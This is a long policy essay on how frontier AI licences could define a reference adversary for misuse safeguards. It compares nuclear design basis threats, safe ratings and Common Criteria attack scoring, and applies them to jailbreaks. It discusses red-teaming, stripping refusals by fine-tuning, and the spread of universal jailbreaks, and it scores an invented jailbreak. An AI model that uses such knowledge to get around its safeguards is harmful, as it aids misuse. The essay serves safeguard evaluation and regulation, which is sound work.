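# Specifying a reference adversary for misuse safeguards in frontier AI licensing proposals

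## What a reference adversary is and why a licence needs one

A reference adversary is an attacker, described in advance by skill, resources and access, whom a safeguard must withstand. Regulators and testing bodies use such descriptions for products that must resist deliberate attack as well as wear and accident. Some proposals would require a licence to release frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day). The licence would certify that a model's safeguards prevent misuse, but this would mean little without specifying which attackers the safeguards must stop.

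Burglary ratings for safes are a simple example of specifying a reference adversary. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), an American product standard, names its classes after the means of attack. A TL-15 safe resists tools for fifteen minutes, at the door and front face only. A TXTL-60X6 safe resists tools, torches and explosives for an hour, and the testers may attack its body as well as its door. According to *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, by the safe company American Security, two skilled attackers carry out the TL-15 test using a list of permitted tools, and the clock runs only while a tool is in use. The safe fails if they open the door or make a hole of six square inches. A buyer therefore knows what kind of attackers the safe has withstood, with what tools and for how long, but has no assurance against attackers with better tools or more time.

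In *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, Blaze (2004) judged this precision about the attacker to be far ahead of usual practice in computer security, and suggested that it came from the safe trade's long history and fairly stable technology. The test conditions favour the attacker, so a container that the US government rates at zero minutes against force may still take an hour to open in the field. Even so, Blaze would not call the ratings lower bounds on security, because a better tool, unknown on the day of the test, can shorten the time. The ratings hold only if tools and techniques stop improving, an assumption he called "perhaps tenuous". That assumption is mostly tolerable for safes, but it is much riskier for AI models, because attacks on them are new and still changing.

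### Safeguards and licences

A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops users from getting harmful help from a model. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute limits the term to technical interventions by developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists a wider range of protective measures, including training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, checking users' identities and having people review flagged material. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Developers engage a red team, a group of people who attack the system, to find and measure weaknesses in its safeguards.

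A description of an attacker has to include their access to the model, because safeguards that work well against someone who can only type into a chat window may be almost useless against someone with a copy of the model's weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Some safeguards, such as the developer's filters and account checks, sit around the model, and anyone who holds the weights can run it without them. Others, such as refusals, are part of the model itself, but fine-tuning (further training) can weaken or remove them. The Frontier Model Forum reports that a few dozen harmful examples have sometimes been enough to do this.

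A licensing finding is the regulator's formal conclusion that an applicant meets the legal standard for approval. One such finding in American drug law rests on a defined burglar. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Security requirements generally*, everyone who applies for or holds a registration to handle controlled drugs must have "effective controls" against theft and diversion, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) must judge these by a set of storage standards. For small stocks of the most tightly controlled drugs, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical security controls for non-practitioners* (2002) calls for a safe or steel cabinet that withstands 10 man-minutes of forced entry, 30 man-minutes of surreptitious entry and 20 man-hours of lock manipulation. A man-minute is one person working for one minute. Where the stock warrants it, the rule also provides for an alarm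 that alerts the police or a control station, so the safe only has to hold until someone responds. UCSB's *storage requirements* tell researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara that the DEA reviews and approves the storage location before it issues a registration, and that nobody may change the arrangement afterwards without permission.

A licence differs from the other instruments that governments and companies use for frontier AI because approval must come before the activity. A voluntary framework is a developer's own commitment to apply certain safeguards if its models reach certain capabilities, and the developer decides whether it has complied. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that nobody yet knows whether such commitments would hold under pressure. Transparency laws, which Zhang says include California's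 SB 53 and the documentation duties in the EU AI Act, require developers to disclose what they do about risk. A developer can meet a duty that only requires disclosure by describing its tests accurately, even if the attacker in them is weak. An authority with the power to halt a model already in use can act only after release, when it can show that something has gone wrong, and that is too late for weights that people have already downloaded. Only a licence requires an official to conclude beforehand that the safeguards are good enough. The applicant carries the burden of proof, as it does in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, say that such an argument starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument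 that it is not.

### Random failure and strategic failure

Regulators already make findings about the reliability of equipment without specifying an adversary. US nuclear plants, for example, keep diesel generators for emergencies. In *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021) counted 136 failures to start in 61,363 attempts across 234 generators between 2006 and 2020. Their mean estimate of the probability of failure is 0.00222 per attempt, or about one failure in 450, with a 90% range of roughly 0.0015 to 0.0030. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses such estimates in its risk models. The method works because next year's starts are produced by much the same process as last year's, and because publishing the estimate doesn't affect the generators.

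Attackers look for the weakest point and react to what the defender does. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, worked through what happens when an analyst treats them like generators, which do neither. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. If he avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they look unlikely to succeed, he will choose the third. The attacks the experts thought most likely then won't happen, because he knew the ranking.

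Secrecy does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting deaths from either to 200,000. Conventional analysis predicts attack B, so the defender spends the whole budget on stopping it. But an attacker who can find out in advance whether B would work will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it would not. Defending against B alone then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. The defender's probabilities were correct given the information he had, but the attacker had better information.

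The example most relevant to licensing concerns past data. Brown and Cox invent a record of 2,111 attacks in which type A succeeded 46% of the time and type B 11%, so the defender seems far more vulnerable to A. They then split the record by attacker.

| Attackers | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 46% | 11% |
| Elite | 50% | 91% |
| Ordinary | 5% | 10% |

B succeeds nearly twice as often as A for both groups. A looked better in the pooled figures because the elite attackers had almost always used it. A defender who relied on those figures and strengthened defences against A would push attackers towards B and roughly double their success rate. A success rate reported without a description of the attackers can therefore lead a defender to guard against the wrong method.

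The same goes for the figures that developers collect on misuse safeguards. If a filter blocks 99% of a fixed collection of harmful requests, that figure looks like the generator's, but it measures performance against static attacks, which are fixed in advance. A regulator may learn very little from it about adaptive attacks, which people revise in response to how the target behaves, since the attacker will concentrate on the remaining 1% and on whatever the collection left out. One standard defence is to retrain a model on the attacks that testers and users have found. The Frontier Model Forum describes this defence as open to a "cat-and-mouse dynamic" and liable to miss novel attacks.

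Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst outcome is least bad across everything the attacker might know. They point to US military planning, which starts from worst-case attacks based on an adversary's capabilities. A reference adversary serves a similar purpose in a licence. The regulator specifies what the attacker can do instead of estimating how likely an attack is. US nuclear regulation does this with its design basis threat, the attacker that a licensed facility must be able to defend against. The regulator also has to limit the specified attacker's capabilities, because an attacker with unlimited time, money and access would defeat any safeguard.

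### Threat models, capability thresholds and red teams

Official documents could easily confuse a reference adversary with three related concepts in AI safety. One is the threat model, which is the whole account of who might do what. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes in it the kinds of people involved, the AI system's capabilities, what those people would do with them and how much damage would follow. A reference adversary is just one attacker from that account, or a composite of several, with the details fixed for use in a test.

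Zhang finds that developers' assumptions about attackers in pre-release testing are routinely implicit or inconsistent, and proposes that testers write them down first, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. The proposed attacker profile covers technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. It has no separate entry for access to the model, which suits Zhang's main subject, models whose weights anyone can download. A licence for a model that stays on the developer's servers would have to add an entry for access.

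A capability threshold is a statement about the model. Developers set a level of dangerous ability, match it to scores on a suite of tests, and argue that a model below that level needs no safeguards because a jailbreak would yield nothing of use. Above that level, it matters who the attackers are. But even the threshold can assume a particular adversary without saying so. Zhang quotes Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. The answer might well be different for a lone amateur, or for a leading state with its own laboratories, even though the model's test scores would be the same.

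Finally, the red team is the group of real people who stand in for the attacker during a test. When a laboratory tests safes, the red team matches the specification by design, because the standard calls for skilled attackers and the laboratory uses them. The match is looser with AI models, because professional red-teamers may be much better at jailbreaks than the amateur a developer worries about, and may also have far fewer hours than a large population of hostile users. If a red team fails, the developer therefore needs a further argument to conclude anything about attackers outside that team.

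### Three ways to bound an adversary

Bounding an adversary defines which attacks a safeguard must withstand. The standard for safes does this mainly by listing methods. *UL 1037*, a summary by the testing company Intertek of changes to a related standard, shows how such a requirement is worded: the container must resist for ten minutes against the tools set out in the next clause. For an AI model, the equivalent would be a library of known jailbreaks that the safeguards must block. Two laboratories running such a test can expect to agree, which is a real advantage in a legal proceeding. But an attack missing from the list does not count, even if it is easy to carry out.

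A regulator can instead fix the attacker's resources and leave the methods open. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) does this by defining a "novice actor" as a person with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. It counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The definition does not limit which jailbreaks the novice may use, so it covers any new technique that such a person could afford and carry out. A model that withstands the novice this year may therefore fail against the same novice next year, even if neither the model nor the wording of the licence has changed.

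The last option is to limit the remaining risk without directly describing the attacker. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative objective in which a system is acceptable if the yearly probability that it causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. This comes closest to what the public presumably wants from a licence, but it is very hard to test. If a hundred people a year made a serious attempt, each attempt would need a chance of success below about one in a billion. No red team could observe a rate that low, so the applicant has to calculate it, which requires assumptions about attackers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* uses a curve for a novice's chance of success after a given amount of time and a distribution for how much time novices will be willing to spend. That distribution is an estimate of what hostile people will choose to do,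 which Brown and Cox warn a defender may be unable to know.

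## The design basis threat in nuclear licensing

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US civilian reactors, wrote its first design basis threat in 1977. The name comes from engineering, where a structure's design basis includes the conditions it must withstand, such as a flood or earthquake of a certain size. The NRC has revised the threat several times since, leaving a long record of how a reference adversary works in practice.

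### The attacker in the regulations

The current definition, in *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* of the online federal regulations (eCFR), has one version for radiological sabotage, which is deliberate damage that could expose the public to radiation, and another for theft of material usable in nuclear weapons. All nuclear power plants must defend against sabotage. Two fuel factories, in Virginia and Tennessee, must defend against both sabotage and theft, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. The attackers are almost the same in both versions.

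| Attribute | Public description | Missing from the public text |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and tactics | One group at one entry point, several groups at several, or individuals acting separately; open assault, stealth or deception | How many people |
| Training and motive | Military training and skills; willing to kill or die; able to identify the equipment they need to reach | Length or level of training |
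| Inside help | An insider who passes on information, takes part in the attack, or both | How many insiders |
| Weapons and tools | Hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and long-range accuracy; explosives and incapacitating agents that a person can carry | Types and amounts |
| Vehicles | Land and water vehicles for transport; vehicle bombs on land or water, possibly timed to coincide with an assault | Size of the bombs |
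| Cyber attack | "A cyber attack" | Skill, access and time |

The NRC gives plant operators the missing details in documents that it protects as safeguards information, a legal category for material that is sensitive but unclassified. An attacker who knew the figures could bring one more person than the guards had planned for, or a slightly larger bomb. But the secrecy also prevents the public from judging whether the NRC has chosen a strong or weak attacker.

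The entry for cyber attack is the least detailed. In a proposed security rule, the NRC (2026) explains that operators must protect their safety, security and emergency systems against cyber attacks up to the design basis threat, and that they can choose between approved guidance documents. The public standard for cyber attack, the kind of attack closest to AI misuse, consists mostly of recommended defences and does not describe the attacker's skill or available time.

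### Where the operator's duty ends

Nuclear law also sets an upper limit on the attacker that licence applicants must protect against. The NRC's *§ 50.13 Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* does not require them to provide design features or other measures specifically to protect against attacks by such enemies. The rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces in full with its 1967 date, covers any enemy, "whether a foreign government or other person".

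In an early test of the rule, a federal appeals court upheld it in 1968 after the NRC's predecessor declined to make licensees near Cuba protect their plants against missile attack. According to a later appeals court opinion, *Public Citizen v. NRC* (Hall, 2009), the agency reasoned that no reactor design could practicably withstand the full range of modern weapons, that the nation's armed forces and internal security services already existed to deal with them, and that the whole country shares the risk of enemy attack.

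Read literally, the exemption might cover any terrorist group at war with the United States, and the nuclear industry has tried to use it that way. In 1994 the industry argued that it should not have to install barriers against vehicle bombs. The NRC replied that building a vehicle barrier was much more practical than stopping a missile. In 2007 the NRC added that the test is whether attackers have capabilities "against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend", regardless of their identity, sponsorship or nationality. On this reading, an operator must defend against a foreign government's commandos if they come with rifles and a truck, but not against a hijacked airliner, whoever is flying it.

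The NRC has kept the exemption in Part 53, its new licensing framework for advanced reactors, under *§ 53.110 Attacks and destructive acts* (CustomsMobile).

### How the definition supports a licence

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC must make sure that a plant it licenses is compatible with national defence and security, and that people's health and safety have "adequate protection". The Act does not define that phrase, but the courts have partly clarified it, as Hall summarises. Adequate protection is less than absolute protection, so the NRC may accept some risk. It must not consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate, but it may consider cost when requiring measures beyond that level.

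The design basis threat turns this vague standard into something an official can check. The operator submits plans for physical security, guard training, emergency response and cyber security, and NRC staff assess whether they would defeat the attacker described in the regulations. Inspectors later check whether the operator is following them.

A licence depends on the guards' ability to stop attackers within the design basis threat and on the government's ability to deal with stronger ones. The NRC has to be satisfied that the public has adequate protection from these stronger attackers too, and it relies on other federal agencies to prevent their attacks and on measures at the plant to limit the damage. Its evidence for this part of the finding is harder for outsiders to assess. It includes engineering studies of a limited number of plants and a tabletop exercise in March 2006, in which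 officials from the NRC, the FBI and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security talked through an aircraft attack.

### Revisions and the aircraft dispute

The 1977 design basis threat included attackers with hand-held weapons and possibly inside information. In 1994, after an intrusion at a nuclear plant and the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, the NRC added a four-wheel-drive vehicle that the attackers could use for transport or as a bomb. The NRC described this change as a prudent step beyond adequate protection, and it analyzed the costs and benefits of the new barriers.

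After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC issued a non-public emergency order to operators in February 2002 and two more in January and April 2003. Orders bind existing licensees directly, so the NRC did not have to wait for a new regulation. The NRC (2005) then proposed to make the April 2003 requirements generally applicable. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress told it to consider twelve factors in doing so, including suicide attacks, large coordinated teams and threats from the air.

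The NRC's final rule, *Design Basis Threat*, followed in March 2007. It added coordinated groups at several entry points, attackers willing to die, waterborne bombs and cyber attacks. This time the NRC presented the new level as necessary for adequate protection, so it could not lawfully weigh costs in setting it.

The rule left out attacks from the air. In 2004 a campaign group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, had asked the NRC to include attackers as strong as those of September 2001, and to require shields of steel beams and netting around key buildings. The NRC refused to require the shields. The groups Public Citizen and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace went to court, and so did the state of New York.

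The Ninth Circuit ruled for the NRC in 2009. All three judges accepted that the NRC could limit the design basis threat to what a private force can reasonably be expected to handle, and that it could keep the details secret. They disagreed about aircraft attacks. Hall, writing for the majority, compared an airliner to a missile. Guards can fight attackers who arrive in a truck, but private guards have no anti-aircraft weapons to stop a plane, and no attackers remain to fight after it crashes. The majority thought it plausible that other agencies would prevent most such attacks and that measures at the plants would limit the effects of the rest.

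Judge Sidney Thomas dissented on this point. Nobody disputed that terrorists might fly an airliner into a plant, he wrote, and the available studies, some of them commissioned by the NRC, found that some plants might not withstand the impact. The NRC based its reassurance on site-specific studies that contradicted those findings. The majority only had to decide whether the agency had acted arbitrarily, so its ruling establishes that the NRC could lawfully leave such attacks out of the design basis threat, but not that a plant would survive one. Thomas's objection about whether plants would survive still seems serious.

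The majority did limit the NRC's discretion in one respect. In 1968 the court had given the agency very broad discretion to ignore enemy attack and sabotage when judging adequate protection. Hall wrote that this would no longer apply, because the NRC had since made design basis threats part of adequate protection and Congress had directed it to revise them.

### The rewrite under Executive Order 14300

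In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. For reactor security, it called for reducing unnecessary burdens and focusing on "credible risks". The NRC published its proposed security rule in June 2026. The proposed amendments do not change the attacker described in section 73.1, except possibly the spelling of "cyber attack".

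The proposal was not yet final in the autumn. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 12 January 2027 as the expected date for the final rule. In late October, gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under the order. The public definition of the attacker has therefore stayed in place so far, and the proposed rule would keep it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the secret figures have changed.

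The proposal would change how plants must defend against this attacker. Current rules require at least ten armed responders at each plant. The NRC would drop that minimum and let operators decide how many they need. Operators could also rely partly on police or other off-site responders, or entirely on them with the Commission's prior approval. The barriers would then have to hold until help arrived, as the drug safe has to hold only until someone answers the alarm.

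The proposal would also replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" throughout the security rules. The NRC decided in 2016 that the two phrases mean the same thing in practice.

A larger change concerns "target sets", the smallest combinations of equipment, structures and operator actions whose loss would probably release more radiation than the regulations' reference doses. Under the proposal, a target set would be "achievable" if the design basis attackers could destroy or disable it, staff could not then prevent the release, and the release would be irreversible. If an operator showed that its plant had no achievable target sets, without counting on guards, alarms or staff to intervene, it would be exempt from most of the main physical security rule. Some other duties, such as cyber security, would remain.

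This makes sense for a reactor that physically cannot release much radiation, however well the attack goes. It also relies heavily on the operator's analysis of what the attackers could do.

The NRC estimates that its proposal would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over thirty years, depending on the discount rate. In an NRC press release, Chairman Ho Nieh said that the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the proposal aims to save owners money and would make plants more vulnerable. The dispute is about protection against an attacker whose published description has not changed, which shows that a licence can become much easier or harder to obtain while its reference adversary stays the same.

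### Force-on-force exercises

The NRC tests plants with force-on-force exercises, in which a team playing the design basis attackers mounts a mock attack against the plant's guards. Planners aim the scenarios at possible weaknesses in the plant's defences, so the attack is adaptive to some extent. By law, the NRC must evaluate each plant this way at least once every three years.

In 2025 the NRC carried out 18 force-on-force inspections, including one at a fuel factory. These consisted of 33 exercises. The NRC judged 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective, and listed three more as cancelled. The public report gives only these totals, and the details are in a non-public enclosure.

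A plant's chance of stopping a real attack could be higher or lower than the exercise success rate of 30 in 33, or about 91%. Planners look for weak points, which makes the exercises harder than an attack by people who know little about the site. But plants know when a test is coming, and real attackers might be stronger than the design basis threat.

The exercises are most useful for finding weaknesses that are hard to see in security plans. In a description of the programme, the NRC reported that the exercises still revealed such weaknesses, although fewer than before. Some plants had ineffective exercises even after several earlier rounds of inspection.

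The NRC is now changing the programme. In February 2026, the agency's staff asked the commissioners to approve the revisions proposed in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026). The commissioners voted in April for a system of security inspections that needs about half the previous resources, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). Operators will play a larger part in developing the mock attacks, while the NRC keeps the power to review and approve them.

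The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* compares the new exercises to professional wrestling, because plant staff will run them while the NRC passively observes. The NRC's power of approval partly addresses this concern, but an operator that helps write its own test has an incentive to leave out the scenario it fears most, and an NRC reviewer may not know the site well enough to notice.

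Operators also hold their own drills, which the proposed security rule would reduce. Tactical drills would fall from four a year to two. Each member of a shift would take part in a full exercise once every three years instead of every year, though the plant would still hold at least one a year. The NRC justifies the reductions by citing the operating fleet's mature training programmes. It has asked for comments on whether new operators without such programmes should get the same relief.

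### Did the industry shape the threat?

The most serious official criticism of the design basis threat came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) examined how the NRC had revised the threat in April 2003. The NRC's threat assessment staff had drafted recommendations from intelligence about terrorists' capabilities. The nuclear industry then objected to some of them, including the addition of certain weapons, and the staff changed some of the recommendations. The GAO considered the process generally logical, but concluded that the NRC had created the appearance of basing changes on what the industry thought reasonable and feasible to defend against rather than on the threat itself.

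NRC officials replied that the changes had come from further analysis of intelligence. GAO did not show otherwise, and some readers overstated its finding about appearances. Danielle Brian, of the watchdog group POGO, told Congress that the report was "shocking" and that it detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence".

GAO recommended that the NRC separate threat assessment from consultation with the industry, and the NRC did so. GAO later recorded that the threat assessment branch now gives senior managers its initial view before it has any responsibility for gathering comments, and that another branch evaluates those comments first. GAO also wanted the commissioners to adopt explicit criteria for approving changes to the threat. But the NRC acknowledged in the 2007 rule that it had deliberately not set a precise standard, to keep its flexibility.

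In court, Public Citizen argued that the design basis threat should not depend on what a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against. The petitioners also claimed that any such limit on the size of a guard force must be about money. Hall found no basis for this in the record. She wrote that practical problems could also limit a guard force, such as finding room at a plant for a private "standing army".

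That answer is convincing for an army but less so for five more guards, whose wages are likely to be the main obstacle. The NRC may well have followed the law and never considered costs, but a limit based on what private companies can reasonably do will tend to track what they can afford. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot distinguish the two.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for an AI licence is to define the attacker by capability and decide who deals with anyone stronger. Reactor operators can leave bombers and missiles to the armed forces, but when a foreign government's employee types a request into an AI model, the developer's safeguards are usually the only barrier. Police and intelligence services may find that person only later. An AI version of section 50.13 would excuse developers from stopping hostile states, including those with moderately resourced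 weapons programmes. Anthropic could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping such programmes.

The proposed test for achievable target sets resembles a capability threshold for AI models, since either can exempt a company from most safeguards. Both also depend on the attacker, because a more capable group may be able to destroy equipment or use a hint that a weaker group could not.

GAO's advice to separate threat assessment from industry comment applies at least as strongly to AI. Developers see attacks on their own models first, so a regulator would depend on them for much of its information, but they would have a clear interest in a weak reference adversary.

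The physical constraints on attacking a reactor do not apply to attacking an AI model over the internet. Reactor attackers must assemble a team, obtain weapons and travel to a site protected by armed guards. They will probably get one attempt, and failure may mean prison or death. Someone attacking a model online can fail many times with little consequence, and thousands of others can be trying at the same moment. Defeating 99% of attacks would be impressive for a guard force at a site that might never face one, but a model with the same rate would fail about ten times in every thousand serious attempts.

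Attackers on models also learn from each other. Wells (2006), in *Nuclear Power*, counted 103 operating plants at 65 sites. A plan for getting past the guards at one site would need a lot of reworking at the next. A jailbreak that works on a model may work for every customer of that model, and whoever finds it can post it online for people who could not have found it themselves. The number of attackers in section 73.1 refers to people acting together in one place. A regulator would need to describe a whole population of attackers for a model, including what its members share.

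Secrecy would also be less useful in AI licensing, because a user can discover an account limit by reaching it. Attackers cannot repeatedly test a nuclear plant to learn how large a bomb it is designed to withstand.

One clear advantage of AI is that its safeguards are much easier to test than a nuclear plant's security. A force-on-force exercise needs a mock assault team and ties up the guards, so the NRC is required to hold one at each plant only every three years. Testers can attack a model every day with the same tools that real attackers use, and can retest it as soon as someone publishes a new method.

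## Attack ratings in product certification and cryptography

Frequent retesting helps only if the regulator can tell a serious failure from a minor one. Breaking a model's safeguards in an afternoon reveals a more serious weakness than breaking them after a year's work with stolen documents. Product security certification makes this distinction by scoring each successful attack for the effort it takes. The score, called attack potential, comes from the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international standard that laboratories use to evaluate products such as smart cards, passport chips and payment terminals. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 18045, sets out the evaluation method.

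### How evaluators score an attack

The evaluator tries to break the product and adds up points for any attack that works. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) assigns points for five factors.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to a fortnight 2; up to a month 4; then 3 more per extra month up to four months (13) and 2 more per extra month up to six (17); longer 19 |
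| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke types 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Expertise means general skill, while knowledge of the product covers anything specific to it, from public web pages to secrets that only a few of the developer's staff hold. The window of opportunity reflects how long the attacker needs access and whether anyone is likely to notice. Equipment ranges from free downloads to custom-built machines.

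The total places the attack in a band, and the easiest successful attack determines which of five assurance levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, the product can meet.

| Score of the easiest successful attack | Attack potential it requires | Levels the product still meets |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 |
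| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

A product that aims for level 5 therefore fails if a single attack worth 21 points succeeds. Evaluators also search harder at the higher levels. At the lowest level, they look through public information for known weaknesses. At the top two, they plan a methodical analysis of all the design evidence the developer has supplied.

One of the methodology's examples concerns a limit on guesses, which is similar to a limit on queries to an AI model. Users of an imaginary system choose a PIN of at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no simple sequences, so an attacker facing the shortest PINs has 5,026 to try. The terminal locks for an hour after six failures, but it resets its count every five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five guesses in each five-minute period without locking it, and will find the PIN after 2,513 guesses on average,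 or about 42 hours. A layman with standard equipment could do this, so the attack scores only 1 point and the product fails at every level. The limit slows the attacker but does not give him a query budget, meaning a number of requests after which someone stops him or his money runs out.

The point values are a matter of judgement. The methodology describes them as "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluation authorities adjust them for different technologies. Adding them up also hides who the attacker is. If the other factors are zero, a layman who needs three months and an expert who needs one month both score 10. That may be fine for a payment terminal, whose owner loses the same money either way, but a regulator worried about novices with dangerous intentions would want to know whether the attacker was the layman or the expert. The methodology lets whoever writes the requirements for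 a type of product specify the attacker's level on each factor instead of using the total.

Common Criteria assigns no points for an attacker's motivation when rating an attack. It treats motivation as a factor in choosing an assurance level, and warns that it is hard to derive a probability of attack from motivation except at the extremes.

### Scoring a jailbreak before and after publication

Nobody has agreed on an attack potential table for AI models, so this illustration applies the standard table to an invented universal jailbreak, one that works across most harmful requests in a domain such as biology. A specialist with an ordinary paid account finds the jailbreak in two weeks and publishes it, and a novice then copies it. The developer watches for abuse and bans accounts, so the specialist runs some risk of detection during those two weeks.

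| Factor | Specialist finds it | Novice reuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two weeks: 2 | Less than a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **12 (Enhanced-Basic)** | **1 (Basic)** |

Before publication, the model would meet levels 1 and 2, assuming nobody had an easier attack. Afterwards it would meet none, although the developer had changed nothing. The first score also depends heavily on the account bans. If the developer did not look for abuse, the specialist would have unlimited time, the score would drop to 8, and the model would fail at every level even before publication. The two-week figure is also invented, and a real assessment would use times that red teams have measured.

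Smart card evaluators long ago changed their scoring to separate the work of creating an attack from the work of repeating it. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published for European laboratories by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, calls these two parts identification and exploitation. Identification includes showing that the attack succeeds. Exploitation means repeating it on another card with a script that may be available online. Evaluators score both parts and add the scores.

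On that scale the imaginary jailbreak scores 9 points for identification (3 for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for standard equipment). Exploitation adds 5 points (3 because the novice needs more than an hour but less than a day, and 2 for standard equipment). The total of 14 is still below the 16 that a card needs for the lowest rating. The smart card table has no factor for the risk of losing an account, since it measures access mainly by the number of cards an attacker uses up.

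ENISA's approach assumes that the person who finds an attack shares everything with those who exploit it. A footnote calls this the worst case and notes that criminals who attack cards for profit may not want to help their rivals. The assumption seems more realistic for jailbreaks, because many people who find them are hobbyists or researchers who gain from publishing. It also bears on how a regulator should define a novice, because an unskilled adversary who can search for other people's discoveries is far stronger than one with no access to them.

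The smart card rules also include a counterpart to the universal jailbreak. Some cards hold a master key shared by every card of the type. Once an attacker has extracted it from one card, exploiting the others adds no points to the attack's rating.

### Certificates and new attacks

This certificate describes the product's resistance, at the time of the evaluation, to attacks that a competent laboratory knew about or could devise in the time it had. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at the highest level. Evaluators may estimate how long a full attack would take instead of completing it. The developer can dispute a score with the laboratory and the certification body, but the certification body makes the final decision.

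Experts from chip makers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers keep the list of attacks up to date. Evaluators must consider every type of attack in the smart card list, but the list is not exhaustive, and ENISA encourages laboratories to look for new attacks. The public version only outlines the attacks, and certification bodies hold the details. This approach avoids the main weakness of a fixed library of known jailbreaks.

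The European Union has added legal duties that continue after a product is certified. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) set up the EUCC, a certification scheme that has applied since February 2025. A certificate lasts at most five years unless the national authority approves a longer period. Each year the authorities must check a sample of at least 4% of certificates.

A certificate holder must monitor for new vulnerabilities and analyse the effect of each one. Where applicable, this analysis includes recalculating the attack potential, as in the jailbreak example. If only attackers above the certified level could exploit the vulnerability, it counts as residual, and the certificate remains valid while the holder continues monitoring. If attackers within the certified level could exploit it, the holder must propose a fix and the certification body reviews the certificate.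 If no fix is possible, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.

The certification body can also suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, and the national authority can extend this to a year in total. During a suspension, the holder must tell its customers and stop advertising the product as certified. Neither suspension nor withdrawal recalls cards already issued.

The holder can also ask for a reassessment of an unchanged product to check whether it still resists current attacks. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), specified the possible results. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

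The same amendment adopted the latest smart card attack document, but only for evaluations and reassessments that begin after it took effect. Existing certificates can therefore be based on an older attack list until they expire, unless someone starts a review or reports a vulnerability. Five years may be a reasonable term for a bank card certificate, but an AI licence would probably need a much shorter one.

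Updates are another difficulty, because the EUCC requires products sold as certified to be strictly identical to the one the laboratory evaluated. A change that fixes an exploitable vulnerability normally counts as major, so the product needs a new evaluation. This could put a company at a disadvantage for repairing its product quickly. The scheme therefore lets the laboratory assess a company's patching procedure in advance. The company can then release a patch for a critical vulnerability while the laboratory is still evaluating the patch, provided the company submits it within five working days. AI developers can change their filters much more often than card makers change chips, and a licence that required a full evaluation for each change would leave known jailbreaks working for longer.

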